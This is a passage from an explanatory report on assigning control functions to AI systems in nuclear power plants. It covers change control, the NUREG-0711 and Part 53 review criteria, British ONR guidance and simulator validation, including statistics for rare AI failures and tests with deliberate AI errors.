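The display has to show the expected valve position alongside the actual one so the operator can compare them. The procedure needs a threshold and an action, such as switching to the conventional controller and calling maintenance if a valve is 10 points further open than expected. Training needs a scenario in which the level stays on target while something is wrong.

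If the team leaves the monitoring role out of the allocation record, each later group can do its own work correctly and still miss the omission. Task analysts find no monitoring task, so the staffing plan allows no time for it. The display shows only the level, the procedure has no threshold, and instructors train operators only to respond to alarms.

Suppose a valve that normally sits 70 percent open begins to clog, and the AI has to open it by 1 more point every hour to keep the water level at 50 percent. With the monitoring role in place, the operator notices after about 10 hours, when the valve reaches 80 percent. Without it, the first sign is the low-level alarm, more than 30 hours after the clogging began. By then the crew has lost 20 hours and must take over with the valve fully open and unable to add more water.

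The Idaho project, which supported a digital upgrade of safety systems at a US boiling water reactor plant, shows how findings can move through these steps. The upgrade involved no AI. Kovesdi and colleagues describe the method in detail but leave out the plant's specific results.

In the first workshop, licensed operators ran scenarios on the plant's own simulator with the existing controls. Observers recorded completion times and difficulties, and the operators rated their workload and awareness. This gave the team a baseline to compare with the new design. In the second workshop, two licensed operators talked through nine scenarios at the laboratory, with the existing controls and prototype displays side by side.

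The team had assumed that crews work through procedures one step at a time, so it planned to arrange the displays in a hierarchy. The first workshop showed that operators often acted in parallel, using controls and readings that were all visible at once, and the team redesigned the prototypes to support that. If the team had not written down its original assumption, the display plan's dependence on it would have been harder to notice.

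The results also went into staffing, procedures and training. The team sorted tasks by importance to keep the work manageable. It skipped tasks that the upgrade left unchanged and walked through those that the upgrade affected. It also marked the tasks that the safety analysis relies on, so that they could be timed in detail later. The project hadn't reached validation when the report appeared in August 2022, so the report can't show that this effort improved the control room.

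### What reopens the record

A change to the AI, the plant or the crew's work can make an entry in the record outdated even if no one edits it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise keeping AI systems consistent with a change control process that the plant sets up in advance, but don't list which parts of an allocation to check. The table lists the proposed minimum set of parts to check for the level controller.

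| Change | Entries to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version, test basis, envelope, signs of failure, monitoring role, backup evidence | It may fail in different cases and in different ways |
| New level sensor | Subsystem, test basis, envelope, signs of failure, action outside the envelope | The model receives different data, and other systems may share the sensor |
| Changed procedure | Operator roles and their support, who may change the allocation, backup evidence | The crew may need more time or have different authority |
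| Drift, with no deliberate change | Test basis, envelope, signs of failure | The tests may no longer represent the plant |

A **model update** calls for comparing the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version failed in 6 of 300 simulated disturbances and the new one fails in only 3. All three failures may be cases that the old version handled. A crew trained to step in only for the original six would be unprepared for them. Retraining can also cause overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data.

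A more accurate **new sensor** may still cause trouble. If the old one smoothed out small ripples in the water level, they will be new to the AI, which may move the valve in response. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, the instruments used to control steam generator water level also provide inputs to the reactor protection system and signals that trip the turbine. Replacing a sensor to improve the AI could therefore affect the equipment meant to protect the plant from the AI's errors.

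A **changed procedure** can make a backup fail even if the equipment stays the same. In the earlier example, a typical crew needs 85 of the 100 seconds available to take over after a pump stops. If a new rule requires a second operator to confirm each manual action and this adds 20 seconds, the crew will need 105 seconds and take over too late.

**Drift** is harder to catch because it happens without a work order. The regulators' paper distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the original data no longer represent what the AI receives, for example because deposits build up in a flow meter. In model drift, the model no longer represents the process, perhaps because workers have plugged leaking steam generator tubes. The record must include a measurement that reveals drift, such as the average gap between expected and actual valve position, and the value at which someone must reopen the entries.

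The function and the control requirement aren't in the table, because they come from the plant and not from the agent.

Designers can also reduce how much they have to reopen when the AI model changes. If conventional equipment limits how far and how fast the AI can move the valve, the tests of that equipment stay valid. The team still has to check whether the new model does its job well, but the worst command that can reach the valve remains the same.

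### The paperwork objection

An allocation record can become too large to maintain. A plant with 300 functions, seven plant conditions and 16 entries for each combination would have 33,600 entries to keep up to date. Engineers may then copy old text from one sheet to the next, and readers can't tell which entries were thought through. An outdated record may be worse than none, because people rely on it.

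The Idaho project offers some support for this view. Kovesdi and colleagues judged that a team of operators, engineers, suppliers and human factors specialists settled ideas "orders of magnitude faster" in one room than by exchanging written requirements and comments. They did not measure this, and it comes from one project, but it is plausible because the supplier was there when an operator asked something only the supplier could answer.

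But the comparison covers how to reach a decision, not how to record it. The same team wrote up its results in a summary report, which supported the plant's license application. A written record matters because the team's members will eventually retire or change jobs, while the plant may run for decades. It makes sense to decide in workshops and then write down the result, including the options the team rejected.

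The amount of detail can also depend on the stakes, as it did in Idaho. If only 10 of the 300 functions involve AI, the seven extra entries apply to at most 70 sheets, which adds at most 490 entries. A function that stays the same in several plant states can use one sheet for all of them.

Whether anyone uses the record depends mostly on where it is kept. An engineer ordering a new level sensor won't think to open a record in a licensing archive. The plant's work management system could instead link each component to its entries in the record and hold the order until someone has checked them. To test the record, the plant could give a proposed change to an engineer who missed the workshops and ask which entries it affects. If the engineer overlooks entries that the design team would reopen, the team needs to rewrite the record, and a shorter version may work better.

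## How regulators review the allocation

Before a new plant can run, and before some changes to an existing one, a regulator reviews the allocation record to decide whether the division of work between people and machines is acceptable. In the United States, NRC staff use NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, for this. The current version is Revision 3 (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), which is still the one on the NRC's web page for the guide, and there is no sign of a Revision 4. The criteria are therefore older than nearly all the AI that a supplier would now offer.

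### The nine criteria in NUREG-0711

An applicant can submit an implementation plan describing its method for functional requirements analysis and function allocation, followed by a results summary report, or it can submit only the report. The report must at least explain the methods, list the safety functions and all functional requirements, and give every allocation and its technical basis. If the NRC has already reviewed a plan, the applicant must explain where the work departed from it.

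The NRC staff then apply nine criteria. The guide doesn't list what would fail them, so the last column of the table gives illustrative failures for an AI system that controls steam generator level.

| Criterion | What the applicant submits | What the reviewer checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Method | A structured, documented method based on human factors principles | Whether the team followed it | The team bought the AI first and wrote the reasons afterwards |
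| 2. Updating | A way to keep the analysis current until decommissioning | Whether design changes appear in it | The analysis covers an old version of the model |
| 3. Hierarchy | Goals, functions, success paths and systems, compared with an earlier plant | Whether each function leads down to equipment, software or a human action | The AI is on the equipment list, but no function leads to it |
| 4. Requirements | The purpose of each high-level function and the signals that go with it | Whether the signals show results | A light that shows the AI is running serves as proof that the level is right |
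| 5. Level of automation | A level for each function, with its technical basis | Whether the evidence supports the choice | The only basis is the supplier's recommendation |
| 6. Monitoring and backup | Operators' duties to watch automation, detect its failures and take over | Whether the allocation includes these duties | The operator is the backup, but nobody has estimated the takeover time |
| 7. Overall role | All the functions given to people, taken together | Whether the duties interfere with each other | One operator backs up the AI in six modules at once |
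| 8. Verification | A check of the functions, requirements and allocations | Whether anything is missing | The analysis leaves out heat removal during shutdown |
| 9. Modifications | A revised analysis for changes to an existing plant | Effects on operators' other duties and on shared equipment | The AI shares level sensors with the protection system, and the analysis doesn't mention it |

Criterion 5 is the strongest test of the choice of agent. The NRC accepts several kinds of technical basis, including good experience with the same allocation in earlier plants and tasks that are too fast, repetitive or precise for people. A function can also go to people because it needs their judgment or because doing it keeps them aware of the plant. A learned level controller has no operating record in power reactors. An applicant can argue that the task is repetitive and precise, but this justifies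 automation in general, including a conventional feedback loop, so a reviewer can fairly ask what other basis there is for using AI.

Under two of the other criteria, an AI system could pass review too easily. Under criterion 1, the depth of the analysis can depend on how much the plant's functions differ from those of its predecessor, and on whether the predecessor had problems with them. If AI replaces a conventional controller, the function stays the same, so a company could argue for a light analysis. Reviewers should also consider how much the agent performing the function has changed.

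Criterion 9 calls for a revised allocation when a modification is likely to change who performs a function important to safety. As crews come to rely on an AI diagnosis tool, the allocation can shift without any formal change. When the company files its application, nobody yet knows how far the allocation will shift.

### US law on operators and function allocation

NUREG-0711 is guidance, and an applicant may justify another method. The binding rules are in the NRC's regulations, which now offer more than one route to a license.

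The long-standing rules in Part 50 allow only licensed operators and supervised trainees to handle a reactor's controls. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Part 55 covers the operators' licenses. Part 50 also requires new control room designs to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, but it leaves function allocation to the guide.

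Part 53 makes function allocation a legal requirement for plants licensed under it. The NRC published the final rule on March 30, 2026. Its opening section, in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes the framework as optional. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls it less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available.

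The final Part 53 rule keeps the requirement from the 2024 proposal, in paragraph 53.730(d). According to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), the applicant must provide a functional requirements analysis that addresses how the plant satisfies its safety functions, and a function allocation that assigns those functions to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent characteristics. NUREG-0711 (2012) counts "passive, self-controlling phenomena" as automatic systems, so a reviewer who uses it for a Part 53 application has to separate categories that it groups together.

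Paragraph (d) covers only safety functions. An AI system that controls feedwater for power production might appear only in the concept of operations, a separate document that describes the roles of people and automation in running the plant. The rule doesn't require the same analysis in that document.

The rule's human factors sections have no separate category for AI. *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (eCFR, 2026) defines automation as any device or system that wholly or partly accomplishes a function or task, which includes both thermostats and neural networks. An operator is a licensed "individual", so an AI system that moves control rods is automation and can't count toward staffing requirements.

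Staffing under Part 53 depends on the plant's class. Self-reliant-mitigation facilities don't rely on people to limit the effects of an accident. All other plants are interaction-dependent.

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| People at the controls | Licensed operators and senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| What the staffing plan must show | Enough qualified people in every operating mode, supported by human factors analysis | Enough people to monitor the fueled reactors continually, with someone responsible at all times |
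| Shutdown | Operators can start it immediately from their location | The same |

Even a self-reliant plant therefore can't leave the reactor to an AI system with nobody watching. But paragraph 53.730 doesn't limit how many reactors one person may monitor or require that person to be at the plant. The NRC decides both questions when it approves the staffing plan and the design.

The same section requires direct indication of equipment status and gives relief valve position as an example. This requirement addresses the kind of error that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. It would be hard to satisfy with an AI system's estimate of the valve's position.

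#### The proposals of mid-2026

The NRC has already proposed to change some of these rules. On July 1, 2026, it announced a package covering nearly every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning (NRC, 2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists Parts 2, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 71 and 100 as the regulations the package would amend. These include Parts 50 and 53, which contain the staffing and allocation rules, but not Part 55, which covers operators' licenses.

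Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) covers construction, siting, quality assurance, license renewal, decommissioning funds and fuel enrichment. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) adds emergency preparedness and the duration of licenses. Neither account mentions function allocation or the number of operators. This is weak evidence that the rules on them will stay the same, since a short account of a 553-page proposal can easily omit a change to one paragraph. In August the package was still a proposal, and NRC staff had just held three public meetings on it.

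In a separate proposal from June that bears more directly on operators, the NRC (2026) wants to revise its security and fitness-for-duty rules to reduce the burden on companies where appropriate. Fitness-for-duty rules cover matters such as drug testing and fatigue. A company that names the operator as the AI's backup assumes that the operator is alert, and it would have to recheck that assumption if the limits on working hours changed.

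### Britain and the international standards

British inspectors start from the principle, explained in ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023), that designers should minimize the plant's dependence on human action to keep or restore a safe state. Designers also have to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The NRC's guide instead aims for an allocation that uses human strengths and avoids human limitations. If the task were isolating a damaged steam generator, an American reviewer might ask whether the crew's judgment helps, while a British inspector would first ask why the plant needs a person to do it.

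ONR prefers engineered measures, but designers must also justify the machine's reliability, so this isn't a preference for AI. If they can't justify it, they may be tempted to claim more from the operator instead. ONR warns inspectors about this. When a software system has trouble meeting its safety standard and the company responds with new claims on human action, ONR says human factors and control specialists should examine those claims together. This could easily happen with a learned system, because its reliability is especially hard to demonstrate.

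The British guide is also more explicit about bad reasons for an allocation. ONR tells inspectors to look for choices driven by the features of a commercial product, by the lowest cost, or by the difficulty of making a safety case for software. It also rejects the assumption that an operator must be able to do whatever the technology can't, which amounts to leftover allocation. ONR wants designers to set their criteria before they allocate anything, so that they don't invent reasons afterwards. It considers simple lists of what people and machines do better unlikely to be good practice.

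The guide doesn't mention AI, but some of its advice suits AI well. Automation should be understandable, and it should neither work nor fail without the operator's knowledge. Designers must assume that operators will come to depend on reliable automation. Inspectors should also check that an allocation still works when the plant moves from one state to another, and that safety and security don't conflict. For example, an automatic door that protects a vital area from intruders might also delay an operator who has to reach a valve there in an emergency.

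The international documents mostly describe the allocation process. ONR treats the British edition of IEC 61839 as good practice but cautions that some cases need a simpler or more sophisticated method and that the standard covers only nuclear safety.

| Document | Standing | Approach to allocation |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711 (US, 2012) | Guide for NRC reviewers | Use human strengths, avoid human limitations and justify the level of automation |
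| Part 53 (US, 2026) | Law for plants that choose it | Assign each safety function to people, automation or safety features |
| ONR guide (UK, 2023) | Advice to inspectors | Minimize dependence on people and justify the trade-offs |
| IEC 61839 (2000) | International standard | Break goals into functions, then assign the functions by set criteria |
| IEC 60964 (2009) | International standard | Treat allocation as part of control room design |
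| IAEA-TECDOC-668 (1992) | IAEA guidance | Sort functions into those that must be automatic, are better automatic, should go to people or should be shared |

These documents are not independent of each other. NUREG-0711 lists both IEC standards and the IAEA report in its bibliography, and ONR draws on IEC 61839 and the IAEA report. Their agreement shows that regulators share a method but adds little evidence that the method works for AI.

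### What three regulators say about AI

The 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC deals with AI directly. It sorts AI systems into four regions by their degree of autonomy and the harm their failure could cause. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Region | Autonomy | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Little or none | A tool that searches maintenance records |
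| 2 | High | Little or none | A level controller with tight limits and an independent reactor trip |
| 3 | Low | Possibly serious | A tool that diagnoses a broken steam generator tube for the crew |
| 4 | High | Possibly serious | An AI system that starts emergency cooling |

In region 3, people can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region 4, they may be unable to check it within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to make up for its failure. If the crew no longer has time to check an AI system's output, the system can therefore move from region 3 to region 4 even if its software doesn't change.

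An AI system with a low rating can still cause harm. The regulators describe one that analyzes turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. Less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, which would trip the reactor more often and put extra demands on the protection system.

The three regulators want designers to consider the monitoring work that people take on whenever a machine takes over a function. Operators may distrust the AI and second-guess all its decisions, or trust it so completely that their checks are ineffective. The regulators suggest training crews to recognize AI failures, take control and restore the AI afterwards. They also want companies to consider keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI supports, which matters if those people are expected to take over from it.

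The three regulators' general advice is to use the simplest suitable technology, and they accept that AI may be the wrong choice for some jobs. But their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so a company can't use it to show compliance, and a reviewer can't reject an application for departing from it. If one regulator accepts an AI system, the other two can still refuse it.

### Integrated system validation

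The main practical test of an allocation is integrated system validation. Trained crews handle realistic events on a simulator with the finished displays, procedures and staffing, and the company checks whether people and machines together meet the requirements. For existing plants, the NRC expects to review such a test when a modification may change operators' tasks or make them more demanding, even if the displays stay the same. Minor changes may not need such a test.

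The people who run the test must never have worked on the design. The crews should be typical of those who will operate the plant, so they should be licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers. The company shouldn't pick its best crews or use anyone from earlier evaluations. It trains the crews until their performance is stable, but doesn't train them on the events in the test. The test also covers different crew sizes, including the smallest shift the plant may use.

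The scenarios have to include normal operation, disturbances, accidents and failures of instruments and controls. Some should have operators monitor an important automatic system or take over from it. Others should create sudden changes in workload, or lead people into errors to see whether they recover. The company shouldn't favor textbook accidents or events that it expects to go well. The NRC's example of a problem that procedures don't fully cover is a steam generator tube rupture with failed radiation monitors, which resembles the masked version at Halden.

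Researchers measure the plant's performance and the crew's task performance, situation awareness and workload. For each measure, the company states in advance what result is acceptable and why. This criterion can come from an engineering requirement, an existing control room, a group of earlier control rooms or expert judgment. Keeping the steam generator level above the 25 percent trip limit is an engineering requirement. The time limits at Halden relied on expert judgment, which is easier to dispute.

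Only some measures decide whether the design passes, while the others help explain what went wrong. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before it can accept the design. It also has to leave a margin, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in a test. Finally, it has to state the test's limitations, such as the fact that crews in a simulator don't feel any pressure to keep producing electricity.

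### Why a few simulator runs say little about rare AI failures

Suppose eight crews each handle ten scenarios with an AI diagnosis tool, and the tool is right in all 80 runs. If no failure occurs in *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 80 runs, this limit is 3.7 percent, or about one failure in 27 uses. The real limit is higher because the runs aren't independent. All eight crews face the same ten events, and the model will usually give the same answer to nearly the same readings. As a test of the AI, the exercise is closer to ten runs than to 80, and the limit for ten runs is 26 percent.

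The tool's developers would need 2,995 independent runs without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. No plant can spare its crews for that many runs. The software can run that many simulated events without a crew, but such a test can't show what people do when the software is wrong.

The two questions therefore need separate tests. The first estimates how often the AI fails, using thousands of events and no crew. The second assumes that the AI has failed and measures how often the crew fails as well. The chance that both fail is

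(chance that the AI fails) × (chance that the crew fails when the AI has failed).

Suppose software tests support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that the AI errs, and all 14 crews in a second test recover from an AI error. Fourteen successes still allow a crew failure rate of up to 19 percent. Together, these results put the chance that the AI errs and the crew fails to recover below about 1 in 5,200, with at least 90 percent confidence. This calculation assumes that the errors in the second test resemble those the AI will make in use. It doesn't assume that the crew and the AI fail independently, because the crews were tested with an AI system that was giving wrong answers.

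Small tests are also poor at finding weak takeovers. In the earlier example of a lost feedwater pump, about 25 percent of crews would take over too late. If passing requires every crew to succeed, this inadequate design has a 24 percent chance of passing a test with five crews and about a 2 percent chance with 14.

### Tests with deliberate AI errors

NUREG-0711 already calls for scenarios with failed automation. Its list of failures includes lost processing, lost displays and faults in sensors and controllers, but it doesn't specifically include a system that runs normally but gives a plausible wrong answer. AI needs separate scenarios for that failure. The table lists proposed scenarios, with pass criteria based on the earlier reactor examples.

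| Deliberate error or handover | What the test shows | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reports nothing while a feedwater valve sticks | Whether the crew notices without a warning | The crew restores the flow before the level reaches 25 percent |
| The AI names the wrong steam generator after a tube rupture | Whether approval is a real check | No crew isolates a healthy steam generator |
| The AI gives a false alarm during a real disturbance | Whether it distracts the crew | The crew still meets the time limit for the disturbance |
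| The AI keeps the feedwater valve still after a pump stops, with high confidence | Whether another agent can remove its control | The conventional controller takes the valve and the reactor doesn't trip |
| The AI hands back a valve during an accident in another module | Whether the handover leaves a gap | An agent controls the valve at every moment |
| The original fault is gone and the crew wants the AI back | Whether crews return control safely | The crew checks the inputs and operating envelope first |

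The errors should come from the software tests where possible, because errors that the designers invent may be too obvious, such as a diagnosis that contradicts every instrument on the panel.

The frequency of AI errors in a test is another difficulty. If the AI is wrong in half the scenarios, the crews will learn to distrust it within hours and will catch errors that they would miss after two uneventful years at a plant. The first error each crew meets is therefore the most informative, and it should come after a long series of correct answers. A test with 14 crews provides only 14 first errors, however many scenarios each crew completes.

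The company also needs a comparison with crews that have no AI, as in the display tests described earlier. The test still can't reproduce years of growing reliance on the AI. ONR accepts that some problems appear only in real use, so it asks inspectors to confirm that, once the plant is operating, the company will keep monitoring whether the allocation works.

### Does AI need criteria of its own?

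The literature review described earlier was part of an effort to find out whether the guidance on function allocation is out of date. NRC staff presented the review's findings at conferences in 2025. According to Dickerson, the agency updates its guidance when reviewers need it to or when technology or regulations change. Technology and regulations have both now changed, but the effort has not yet produced a replacement for Revision 3.

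The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say that no specific standard exists for an AI system that helps operators make decisions. For now, they suggest that each company do its own gap analysis. The company would collect the standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, find where they don't fit the system, and cover the gaps with other measures.

The case for keeping the present criteria is that they concern results. A reviewer can already demand a technical basis for giving a function to AI, an explanation of how operators will detect its failure, and a simulator test of operators taking over. Part 53's definition of automation already covers AI. Criteria written for today's models could also be obsolete before the first plant to use them is finished.

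NUREG-0711 allows reviewers to ask for details about an AI system, but does not ensure that they will. An applicant could answer all nine of its criteria without stating the AI's operating envelope, the data behind it or the version tested. One reviewer might request all three under "technical basis", while another might accept a good average score. Higgins and colleagues found similar gaps for automation whose share of the work changes during operation.

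Separate criteria for AI would require a definition of AI, and suppliers would have a reason to keep their products outside it. The three regulators define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. A supplier could call a product that learns from data "advanced control" and argue that holding a water level doesn't need human intelligence.

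It would be better to add a criterion based on what engineers can show about an agent. If they can't work out from its rule how it will respond to every permitted input, the applicant would have to state the operating envelope and the version, provide test results for that version, and identify an independent way to detect its errors. This criterion would apply to a neural network, whatever it is called, but not to a simple trip circuit, and the rest of the guide would stay technology-neutral.

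The wording of a review criterion cannot settle how much evidence is enough, because there is no method yet for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. Applicants could not honestly meet a criterion that required this number. Until a method exists, a reviewer has good grounds to approve an AI system only if the applicant shows that the plant stays within its safety limits when the AI is wrong.
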